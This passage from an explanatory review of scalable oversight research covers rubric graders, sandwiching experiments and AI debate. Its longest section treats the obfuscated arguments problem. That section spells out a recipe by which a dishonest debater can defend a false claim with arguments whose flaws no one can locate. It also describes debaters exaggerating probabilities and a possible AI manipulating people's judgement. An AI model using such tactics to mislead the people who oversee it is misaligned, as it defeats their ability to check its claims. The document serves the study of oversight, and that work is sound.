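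These graders are cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that all the grading in a small experiment, a 50-step training run, cost about $12. The average score on a separate set of prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, although the researchers also used those prompts to choose the best version of the model. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) has the model grade its own answers during training instead of using a separate grader, so far only on medical questions. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) also has the model write its own criteria. The model could write a few trivial ones that almost any answer meets, so the method also rewards answers for satisfying an outside rubric. *Reward Engine* (2026) reports using its grader to select among generated candidates. It tests the grader against counterexamples first and keeps it fixed while it is in use.

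It's harder to establish how much the leading labs rely on such graders. Irving gives a secondhand account of training against critiques, and Shan and Shao list OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, from 2024, among methods that apply a fixed set of written principles, but neither source shows how much of a lab's training works this way.

The graders' documented origins are mostly in other work. In their introduction, Shan and Shao start the history with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method for training a model on AI feedback guided by written principles. They then connect rubrics to rule-based rewards and to process supervision, citing Lightman and colleagues for the latter. They don't mention debate in the introduction. A rubric splits judging into small checks, much as Ought's factored evaluation did, but the only documented link to Ought is indirect, through process supervision.

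McAleese and colleagues distinguish two lines of research on criticism. In self-correction, a model criticises a draft in order to improve it, and they place Constitutional AI in this group. In scalable oversight, the criticism is meant to help a judge. Their own critic belongs to the second line, and they cite debate as one of its founding proposals. A 2025 finding cited in *Reward Engine* casts some doubt on the value of self-correction, since simply prompting the model again can account for gains that researchers had credited to critique.

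### Testing oversight with people who know less

Methods for supervising work that people can't check are hard to test, because nobody knows the right answers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed a solution called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than some people but worse than others. The less knowledgeable people use an oversight method to try to get reliable answers from the model, without help from the experts or access to anything they have written. The experts then score the result.

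In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give good health advice without consulting a doctor or the medical literature. If doctors approve of the result, that gives some reason to hope that doctors could use the same method on a model that knows more than they do. Cotra suggested helping the non-experts by, among other things, splitting the problem among many people, as in HCH, and having models explain themselves, possibly through debate. Ought's film review experiment already had a similar structure, since the judges saw only fragments of a review and Ought's staff had read all of it.

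*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experiment based on the proposal, run at Anthropic. Its very simple oversight method was to let people chat with the model. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many academic and professional subjects. The other had five minutes to answer questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words that would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

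| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model beat both the model and their own unaided scores, which is encouraging for such a crude method. But they still didn't know when to trust it. When their combined vote was most confident, at 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories. This overconfidence is a problem because someone actually supervising a model would have to act on that confidence.

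The experiment was also easier than real sandwiching. Existing answer keys replaced the experts, and participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Nobody trained the model on the results. Bowman and colleagues also dropped the best of the five participants in each group, because these two outscored the model without help, at 84% and 89%. This was necessary because non-experts in a sandwiching experiment must know less than the model, but it made it harder to detect cases where the model's help was useless.

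Other researchers soon adopted the design. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) describes using it to test whether smaller models' imperfect labels can train larger ones, and to develop benchmarks that models label instead of people. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who ran debate experiments with student debaters from New York University, calls sandwiching "the dominant paradigm" for measuring progress. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 mathematics experiment has the same structure, with a weaker model as the non-expert and an answer key as the expert. It is more demanding than Bowman's study in one respect, because it trains the stronger model on the judge's verdicts and measures how its accuracy changes. But it can't show how well a human judge would do in the same role.

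Sandwiching also needs experts whose verdict counts as correct. Michael argues that this leaves out the problem of working out what a person really wants, since nobody else is an expert on that. In his proposed variant, specification sandwiching, an AI helps people think through their wishes, and they then judge whether the new version is an improvement. Michael accepts that an AI might manipulate them into approving it, and says researchers would need to find conditions under which people's later judgement is reliable.

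### Would companies have built critics anyway?

Companies would have had good reasons to build critics and graders even if debate research had never existed. They need a reward for tasks with no answer key, and a model's grade costs far less than a person's. Shan and Shao give three motives for using rubrics: people can see why an answer scored well, developers can control what they reward, and models can keep improving without outside supervision. None of these motives depends on worrying about how to supervise systems smarter than people.

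The ability to criticise also came largely from general progress in language models. Saunders and colleagues found that InstructGPT-style models wrote surprisingly helpful critiques without any training in critique. Two years later, an ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt caught substantially more planted bugs than the human contractors did. Anyone who asked these models for criticism would have discovered that they could provide it.

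However, OpenAI's critic models are clearly connected to debate. Saunders and colleagues cited both debate and amplification, tested a version of debate, and thanked Christiano for discussions. OpenAI called AI help with feedback a pillar of its alignment strategy, "starting with the work on debate and recursive reward modeling". (Recursive reward modeling, a related 2018 proposal, uses models to help people evaluate other models.) McAleese's paper came from OpenAI's scalable oversight team, which chose to study code partly because it was one of the most economically important uses of language models, so the commercial and safety motives overlap even here.

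This evidence suggests, though it cannot prove, that critics and graders would have been developed at about the same time without the 2018 debate paper. Commercial incentives are a weaker explanation for how researchers tested them. As Cotra pointed out when proposing sandwiching, a company that wants a good medical model and can hire doctors has no reason to have laypeople train it instead. A company selling a code reviewer also has little need to know whether the model detects bugs that it doesn't report, as long as customers like the reviews.

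## The obfuscated arguments problem

A critic can help a judge only with flaws it can find. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a type of argument in which both debaters know the conclusion is false but neither can find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument and said they had no fix for it.

Debate is supposed to work by narrowing a dispute until the judge can settle it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. A second AI reviews the code and objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI defends the function step by step, the reviewer challenges a single call to an outside library, and eventually they disagree about which version of that library the program uses. The judge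 can look this up without understanding the rest of the code.

Now suppose the programmer has put everything into one giant function. As Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) point out in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, it is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer can't be sure where they are, and the programmer probably doesn't know either, so the reviewer has nothing specific to object to.

### What makes an argument obfuscated

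Barnes and Christiano give these conditions:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong.
- A small number of flawed steps is enough to make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that no simple way of searching it is likely to reach a flaw.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

This is harmful because some correct arguments are also very long and also fail if a few steps fail. A dishonest opponent can claim that such an argument contains a mistake that is too hard to find. The judge then hears the same exchange whether the argument is correct or flawed. One debater says the argument is probably sound, and the other says it probably isn't but can't point to an error.

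The honest debater might still win by showing that any mistake in their argument would have been easy to find, because the opponent's failure to find one would then count in the argument's favour. So the problem also requires that the honest debater can't convince the judge that mistakes would be easy to find. That claim may be false, or the debater may know it only from long experience with similar questions, which is hard to pass on to a layperson.

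Changing the burden of proof doesn't help. If an argument stands until someone finds a flaw in it, a liar can win with obfuscated arguments, but if a debater can defeat an argument just by saying it has a flaw somewhere, a liar can defeat any long honest argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. Barnes said on AXRP that she worried about forced draws as much as dishonest wins, because a method that nearly always ends in a draw is useless.

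The rules also can't simply ban long arguments. Much expert knowledge is tacit, so spelling out an expert's short line of thought for the judge can turn it into a huge argument. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more answers than they could prove to a layperson this way.

### The physics debates

Barnes and her colleagues at OpenAI found the problem by having people play the debate game. Two people who understood physics argued for rival answers, one honestly and one not, in front of a judge who knew much less. One question was about an ice cube with a large air bubble inside, floating in water. When it melts, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same? (It stays the same.)

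The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Workers recruited online often judged carelessly, so the team added a screening test. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and miss at least one easy physics question.

The team looked for dishonest strategies that worked, changed the rules to stop them, and tried again. At first, debaters could write whatever they liked, and the dishonest one evaded awkward questions by ignoring them, pretending not to understand them, or changing the subject. Even clever judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably tell who was right. Under the new rules, each debater listed separate claims, and the other could object to them. One disputed claim then became the topic of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

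A debater also lost a small part of their score each time they chose which claim came next. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is wins the points back by reaching it. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument keeps losing points because there is no mistake to find. Without this penalty, the dishonest debater could also keep returning to the same question, so that the debate never reached anything the judge could understand.

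Another trick was to make only true claims that together suggested something false, which left the honest debater with no false claim to attack. The team responded by adding to every round the question of which answer was better given everything the debaters had said. If the claims didn't support the dishonest answer, the honest debater could choose this question and explain why.

Ambiguity was harder to deal with. Suppose a debater wants to show that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four. The debater claims that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. When challenged, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5 for the first range, and 5 and 7 for the second. Each answer is correct if "between" includes the endpoints. But adding the counts only works if "between" means something else, so that the ranges don't overlap, and here 5 has been counted twice. In the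 physics debates, a dishonest debater did the same with "the iceberg", which sometimes included the air bubble inside the ice and sometimes didn't.

The remedy was cross-examination. The system saves a copy of an AI debater each time it makes a statement, so the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't choose whichever meaning is convenient. If it answers consistently, the opponent can attack whichever claim is false under that meaning. If its answers vary, the opponent can ask several times and show the judge the contradiction. The experiments used human debaters, who can't be copied, so a debater who got an unexpected answer could return to the original statement and replay the debate from there.

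Debaters could also win more often by overstating probabilities. If an event's correct probability is 98% and a dishonest debater says 99.99%, the event usually happens and the dishonest answer looks slightly better. A debater trained to win as often as possible would therefore learn to exaggerate. The team switched to a scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes, and debaters tried to maximise their expected score instead of their number of wins.

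In all these cases the honest debater knows what is wrong, and the new rule stops the opponent from hiding it. Such a rule doesn't help an honest debater who doesn't know what is wrong. Barnes met an early case of this while playing both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

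Irving, who had hired Barnes at OpenAI, gave the same history to 80,000 Hours in August 2026. The team quickly found and fixed a series of flaws, then got stuck on this one. A liar would present a complicated, plausible argument, and when the honest debater said it was muddled, the liar would ask where the flaw was. Irving said there was still no good solution.

Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, and they published three examples. At the early forks in each argument, it was unclear which half contained the mistake. The honest arguments they published for comparison were also unwieldy, each with about 30 parts when less than half of it had been written out. At the ends of the branches, the debaters disagreed at most over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely. To side with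 the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a physics claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

### Does RSA-2048 have any factors?

Their simplest illustration is the question of whether RSA-2048, the product of two very large primes, has any prime factors smaller than itself. Computers can quickly test whether a number of this size is prime, but when Barnes and Christiano wrote, finding the factors of RSA-2048 was far beyond any known method.

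The honest debater says yes, because a standard test, proven never to mislabel a prime, shows that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater says no, picks some number X, and argues that there are no prime factors because there are none below X and none above it. The dishonest debater chooses X so that each half of the argument seems about equally likely to be wrong.

The honest debater knows that at least one half is wrong but can't say which. Anyone who could reliably say which, and could keep doing so as the range got smaller, could factor the number. If the debaters divide the range into a thousand parts, at most two contain a prime factor, so nearly every claim that a part contains none is true. Meanwhile, the dishonest debater claims that the honest proof also contains an error that is too hard to find.

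Barnes and Christiano didn't believe that this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments are too easy to tell apart. The proof behind the test is fairly short, and checking it is much easier than factoring a huge number. The honest debater could probably explain this to the judge, who would then treat a failure to find an error in the proof as good evidence that there isn't one, but wouldn't draw the same conclusion from a failure to find a factor. The rules could also forbid arguments that depend on a search everyone knows to be hopeless. But in the physics debates, neither the honest nor the dishonest arguments had such an obvious warning sign.

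### How to build one

Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe. Someone who has to defend an answer, whether or not it's true, can proceed like this:

1. Choose a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would say. It should also be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it would help to prove the answer.
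3. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer.
4. Defend both of these points in the same way, with new sub-claims.

Suppose a debater defends a wrong answer using ten independent sub-claims, each with a 50% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. At least one is therefore almost certainly false, and it's easy to reach a false conclusion from false assumptions. But nobody, including the debater who chose the sub-claims, knows which ones are false.

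About half of the ten sub-claims will be false, so an opponent who picks one at random has a reasonable chance of choosing a false one. But the debater then defends it with further sub-claims, and the opponent has to guess again. A version of the problem in formal logic shows how quickly the number of guesses grows.

Let F be a false claim, and let A be any statement that is 50% likely to be true. The debater asserts A and also that A implies F. In formal logic, an implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, the implication is false if A is true and true if A is false. So exactly one of the debater's two assertions is false, but nobody knows which.

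To defend A, the debater picks another coin-flip statement B and makes two new assertions:

- B ⇒ A
- (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

Both of these are true if A is true, but if A is false, exactly one of them is false, and B determines which. The debater defends the other original assertion in the same way, with a third statement C. There are now four assertions, and still only one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024, and an opponent who guesses in every round has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false one.

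The rules of the physics debates let the honest debater point out that two claims can't both be true, but the judge still has to find out which one is false.

### What a judge can learn from spot checks

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is flawed, and the conclusion depends on all of them. A judge who checks 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the flaw. If the judge initially thought the argument was 50% likely to be sound, finding no error in 50 checks should raise that probability to only about 51%. The judge would have to check 950 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw.

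Random checks work much better if the conclusion can be false only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are flawed. In that case, 50 checks on an argument for a false conclusion find a flaw more than 99% of the time. The argument is just as long, but a dishonest debater needs at least 100 errors instead of one.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more natural example. An AI claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers on the subject support it. Suppose most don't. If the AI says that two thirds of the papers do, at least a quarter of the papers it cites are false examples, and checking ten cited papers at random would expose the lie more than 90% of the time. If it says that 50 papers out of 99 do, one false example is enough to change the result, and checking ten cited papers would find it only 20% of the time.

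Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted with arguments that are short enough to search, or robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many flaws. They also thought that many important decisions have no justification of either kind. This is much less than researchers originally hoped for. The 2018 paper had shown that debate could let a judge with modest computing power settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Cross-examination extended this to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. But both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. With realistic debaters, Barnes and Christiano now expected debate to reach only MA, roughly the claims whose proofs are short enough to write out and check.

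At that point an elaborate debate adds little, because both debaters could write out their whole arguments and a model trained to imitate a human judge could check every step. A commenter on the post proposed something similar, with debaters quoting passages from each other's full write-ups. The reply was that this works and is probably close to how a real debate would run, but takes as long as the argument itself. Later protocols were designed to do better by rewarding debaters for robust arguments.

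### Why amplification has the same problem

Amplification has no dishonest opponent, but a bad way of splitting a question can cause the same problem. In the discussion under Barnes and Christiano's post, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a split that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. Suppose the person at the top of the tree asks whether RSA-2048 has a factor in each of a thousand ranges. An assistant that always answers no will be right almost every time, and the person will falsely conclude that none of the ranges contains a factor. A good tree of questions can look the same to that person. To tell the two apart, someone might have to go through the whole tree, which amplification was supposed to make unnecessary.

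Irving told 80,000 Hours that any scalable oversight method, including Constitutional AI, could run into the obfuscated arguments problem. Even a very capable model has limits, so it can explain only part of why something is true or false. If it is good at finding evidence for a claim but bad at finding evidence against it, training can reward it for making the claim even when the missing evidence would have shown the claim to be false. Irving expects this to happen once models become too capable for people to supervise reliably, but he is not certain.

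His reasoning is convincing for methods in which a model has to explain or criticise an answer. It applies less directly to methods that don't rely on the model's explanations. Barnes and Christiano responded to the problem by looking for a method of this second kind, and began to study how people might come to trust what a model has learned from its training data without requiring an argument for each answer. This was one source of the later work on latent knowledge. The problem also matters to anyone who has to check long research written by AI.

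### Was this already known?

The problem was anticipated in theory. The original debate proof assumed that debaters could solve any problem, and researchers understood that real ones couldn't. Barnes and Christiano say that Irving and others had raised the general difficulty years earlier. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a closely related problem, in which a dishonest debater stalls with plausible but misleading arguments that take a long time to refute, until the judge loses patience and goes with a first impression. Enough time solves that problem if the other debater knows the rebuttal, but more time doesn't help much with an obfuscated argument, where neither debater can find the flaw.

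Barnes and Christiano presented as new the claim that people could often create this situation on purpose, in ordinary English, without looking suspicious. A general recipe for doing this would let a dishonest debater turn an easy question into a hard one, so developers could not prevent the problem just by avoiding questions like factoring.

The evidence for a general recipe for obfuscated arguments is weaker than some later descriptions suggest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the experiments and that debaters will therefore probably drift towards it in some settings. The Bernoulli argument supports the first claim. But Barnes told AXRP in 2021 that her team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can produce such arguments in general. The researchers had written and reviewed a number of them, and judged that someone could get good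 at it with practice. She could imagine an expert in mechanics finding some of the arguments suspicious, perhaps because arguments about energy are usually simpler than arguments about forces. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was that this hadn't been done systematically.

In a June 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes gave two reasons why the problem might rarely come up. Her recipe may not work for every claim, depending on how the debaters' knowledge is organised, and honest debaters may usually have a short, robust argument available. The honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. But she thought it was easy to find exceptions, such as a model that learns to translate a language without ever seeing a translation. The model may be right about what a sentence means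 but have no short way to prove it.

### Do language models do it?

No experiment described here clearly shows language models using obfuscated arguments against each other, and most of the experiments could hardly have shown this. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that early debate experiments concentrated on a reading comprehension dataset called QuALITY. The debaters can read the whole text, while the judge sees only short verified quotations from it. So an honest debater can usually find the passage that refutes a lie, and the difficulty is getting the judge to understand it.

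Low success rates for dishonest models don't settle the question either. *limited verification can hurt debate oversight* varied how many questions a judge model could ask to verify the debaters' claims. With a 70-billion-parameter judge, the dishonest debater won 1.9% of debates when the judge could ask no questions and 9.4% when it could ask two. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, it won 18.6% and 26.1%, respectively. These rates are for lies in general, so they don't show what would happen if the dishonest model had learned to build arguments with flaws that its opponent couldn't find.

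Irving explained in reply to Barnes that oversight experiments since 2020 had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". Barnes said one likely cause was that researchers often try to show that debate beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin, which takes so many debates that each one has to be cheap and shallow. She would prefer fewer debates, with well-trained judges who engage deeply and are required to get the right answer almost every time. Irving agreed that this high standard had set her experiments apart from some of the later ones.

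This is a good reason not to be reassured by the later experiments, but it isn't evidence that language models have the problem, because experiments too weak to detect the problem can't show that it exists. And if models can manage only a few turns of debate, as Irving says, the models in these experiments may have been unable to sustain an obfuscated argument even when one would have helped them.

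In the same 2025 exchange, Irving said that he and his colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute hoped to run more experiments with people and to build datasets that probe obfuscated arguments. Recent debate datasets don't necessarily do this. For example, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tests how judges respond to debate, using 100 items on ten scientific developments that few people know about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The study is large, with 507 human judgements and more than 75,000 from models, but its questions aren't built around flaws that the debaters themselves can't find.

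The researcher Jacob Pfau suggested a dataset that comes closer. The question would be whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, and only the debaters would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could describe another correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer. This would test how often an honest debater can find a robust argument when the evidence is a matter of taste. To test obfuscation directly, researchers would also need long arguments for conclusions that both debaters know are false, with a flaw that the researchers can locate but the debaters can't.

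## Debate protocols for debaters with limited computing power

The problem of obfuscated arguments showed how much the 2018 theory of debate depended on debaters having unlimited computing power. Since 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving and others have tried to prove what debate can do when debaters have limited computing power.

### What a weak judge can decide

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by the resources needed to answer them. A computation takes polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, soon gets out of reach of any computer. Five classes matter here:

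| Class | Questions it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A computer can answer them in polynomial time | Is this number prime? |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time | Does this large sudoku have a solution? |
| MA | Like NP, but the checker can use random choices and may sometimes be wrong | Would most reviewers accept some plan for this project? |
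| PSPACE | A computer can answer them with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time | Can the first player force a win in Go with a turn limit? |
| NEXP | Every "yes" has a proof, but the proof can be exponentially long | Can anything satisfy all of the exponentially many constraints that a short program generates? |

A debate protocol decides a class of questions if, for every question in the class, the debater with the right answer can force a win before a polynomial-time judge.

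Irving and colleagues proved that a debate with a polynomial number of turns can decide any problem in PSPACE. By comparison, a judge working alone can decide problems in P, and a judge who checks one AI's proof can decide problems in NP. Their proof is short because every PSPACE question can be restated as whether the first player can force a win in a two-player game, where a quick check of the final position determines the winner. Alice, who argues for "yes", makes the first player's moves, and Bob makes the second player's.

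Take a small example. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but Alice claims there are seven.

1. Alice has to split her count. She claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob contests the second figure.
2. She claims one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob again contests the second.
3. She claims one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob contests the second.
4. She claims that 15 is prime and 16 isn't. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

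The judge only had to add some small numbers and test one of them. A debate over all the numbers up to 2²⁰⁰ would take about 200 rounds, which is still manageable. But Bob needs the true count for each half to know which half to contest. The theorem assumes that he can compute these counts, though the best method that Irving and colleagues cited would take him roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that cross-examination, in which separate copies of a debater answer questions, extends debate to NEXP. Suppose Alice has a proof that is too long to write down. Bob picks a few lines, and copies of Alice report their contents. The copies can't see each other's answers, so Alice's safest way to make them agree is to settle the whole proof in advance. The judge checks only whether those few lines fit together. But an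 honest Alice must find an exponentially long proof, and an honest Bob must be able to find the mistake in a false one, so this result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

### Human judgement as an oracle

In the 2018 theorem, the judge is an algorithm. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any yes-or-no question in one step. A task is a set of instructions that consults the oracle at some of its steps. Both the judge and the debaters can consult it, and the debaters' access represents an AI's ability to predict what people would say. Only the judge's questions take up human time.

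Adding an oracle for human judgement changes which theorems are useful. IP = PSPACE, a result from 1992, shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any PSPACE question. A second debater would be unnecessary if this worked with human judgement, but the proof doesn't carry over. It rewrites the computation as polynomials, which the verifier tests at random points, and most of those points don't correspond to any real input. If one step depends on whether a person would find a contract clause fair, the verifier would need that person's verdict on something that isn't a clause. The theorem is also false for some oracles.

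In complexity theory, a result relativizes if it stays true when all parties get access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. In 2025 the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute argued that a result about interactive proofs "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety, according to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026). The 2018 debate theorem relativizes because Alice and Bob can play the same game and the judge can consult the oracle at the end. On this view, the reason to have a second debater is to restore what the verifier loses when it can't look inside human judgement.

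The requirement is a rule of thumb that doesn't apply where a program can do all the checking. Meeting it is also not enough, because an oracle for human judgement represents people's limits but not the debaters'.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Doubly-efficient debate gets its name from requiring both the judge and the honest debater to be efficient. The dishonest debater can still have unlimited computing power. Suppose that following the instructions takes T steps. The simplest version goes like this:

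1. Alice writes out all T steps, including her prediction of each human judgement.
2. Bob points to one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, which takes at most one human judgement. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

In the prime example, Alice would write 16 lines, each giving a number, whether it is prime, and the number of primes so far. To reach a count of seven, she has to get at least one line wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the same 16 tests. Neither of them does much more work than the original computation requires. But Alice has to write out the whole computation, which she couldn't do for the numbers up to 2²⁰⁰.

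Brown-Cohen and colleagues first prove this for an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question. The debaters need on the order of T log T steps, and the number of human judgements the judge needs doesn't depend on T. With cross-examination, the judge doesn't have to read the whole transcript, and the judge's computing time grows only with log T and the length of a single question to the oracle. Without cross-examination, the judge's computing time also grows with the memory the computation uses.

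People don't always agree, so another theorem allows an oracle that says yes with some probability. Suppose the task is to review the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves one out and predicts that 75% of people would call it clearly flawed. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to 75%. If he doesn't, they draw a random number together to decide which answer the transcript uses. Each supplies a number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and drop any whole part, so neither can control the result.

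Tiny errors in these probabilities could add up over a long computation, so the theorem requires a limit on how sensitive the instructions are. If no oracle probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer may change by at most Kδ, for some number K. The judge then needs on the order of K² human judgements. In the worst case K grows in proportion to T, but the protocol saves effort only if K is well below √T. The honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and the judge can be more certain by repeating the debate and taking the majority result. The researchers also checked a version of this theorem in the proof assistant Lean.

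Both results extend to tasks in which Alice first has to come up with a solution or a plan, as long as people could check it step by step. These tasks make up NP and MA with the human oracle added. The 2023 paper shows that a debate can settle such a question with a few human judgements instead of one for every step. It doesn't enlarge the range of questions, because Barnes and Christiano had already lowered their expectations for realistic debaters to MA in 2020.

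The theorems assume that the debaters can accurately predict human judgements and write out an argument that people could check in full. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens if some of the human judgements are wrong.

Writing out the full argument may be the hardest of these conditions to meet. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post, considers a model that has learned a quick way to answer a question from its training data, when a justification that people could check might be as long as the data itself. Debaters could instead expand only the disputed steps. If Alice's short argument has 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 that people can judge, the full argument has a million steps, but expanding one disputed step takes only about 2,000 in total. However, expanding only disputed steps brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments, because Bob may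 not know which of the first 1,000 steps to dispute.

One idea was to let Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question she relies on. If she claims to know that a huge number has no factors in certain ranges, Bob can multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product. Because he knows the factors, he can show that she can't answer the question. But the planted question has to look just like the real ones, and for some problems nobody can make such a question efficiently. This is true of proof-of-work puzzles, where the task is to find an input that gives a particular output from a cryptographic hash function.

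### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras tried a different approach, in which Bob only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the flaw. Alice has to find a mistake in his estimates.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice bets that Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
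3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. Bob's new figures imply a probability for the claim that Alice split. If it differs from his earlier figure in the direction she bet on, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses. Bob's payoff is the reverse of hers.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
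6. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim that depends on ten subclaims all being true. Exactly one subclaim is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0% and each subclaim 90%, which is consistent with one of the ten being false. Alice picks a subclaim for the last round and bets that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she gains nothing, even though Bob never found the flaw.

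Brown-Cohen and colleagues state the main theorem in terms of d, the number of levels of splitting, and ρ, a measure of how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts. In the July 2026 version of the paper, the completeness half says that if Alice answers honestly and has a suitable argument, her average payoff on nearly all questions is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. The soundness half says that if Alice, honest or not, is right on only 70% of questions, some Bob can hold her average payoff to about 70% of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. So she does best by answering correctly.

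Bob needs more computing power than Alice, though not exponentially more as the questions get longer. However, the bound on his size includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is only practical for splits into very few parts. The proof also shows only that a winning Bob exists. It constructs him using the true answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find him some other way.

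The definition of stability (the condition on Alice's argument) caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error.

### Why honest arguments have to be stable

Under the corrected definition, a split is ρ-stable if the main claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. For example, if the claim is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two thirds of them did, ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. If a claim depends on 100 steps all being right, ρ is 100.

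In the earlier example with ten subclaims, suppose instead that all ten are true and Bob is the liar. He can give the same figures as before, 0% for the main claim and 90% for each subclaim. He is then completely wrong about the main claim but only 0.1 away from the truth on each subclaim. If the argument has more levels, he can do this again at each one, reducing his error to 0.01, then 0.001, so Alice earns little for catching him. If ρ were 4 and Bob were completely wrong about the main claim, he would have to be off by at least 0.25 on some subclaim. The rewards also grow by a factor of ρ each round, so Alice gains more when she catches him than she lost in earlier rounds.

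Only the completeness half of the theorem needs stability. An unstable argument can fail even if it is correct, but soundness holds for every argument, so a liar gains nothing by using an unstable one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that stability is necessary for usefulness and not for safety. The protocol may reject something true that both debaters know, because it can't distinguish a true unstable argument from a false one. Developers could notice if this happened often, since Alice's average payoff would fall below a known threshold.

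Mathematical proofs are an obvious example of unstable arguments, because one wrong step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write proofs for a program like Lean to check, and use debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving also reported in 2025, before the definition of stability changed, that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. However, a judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent.

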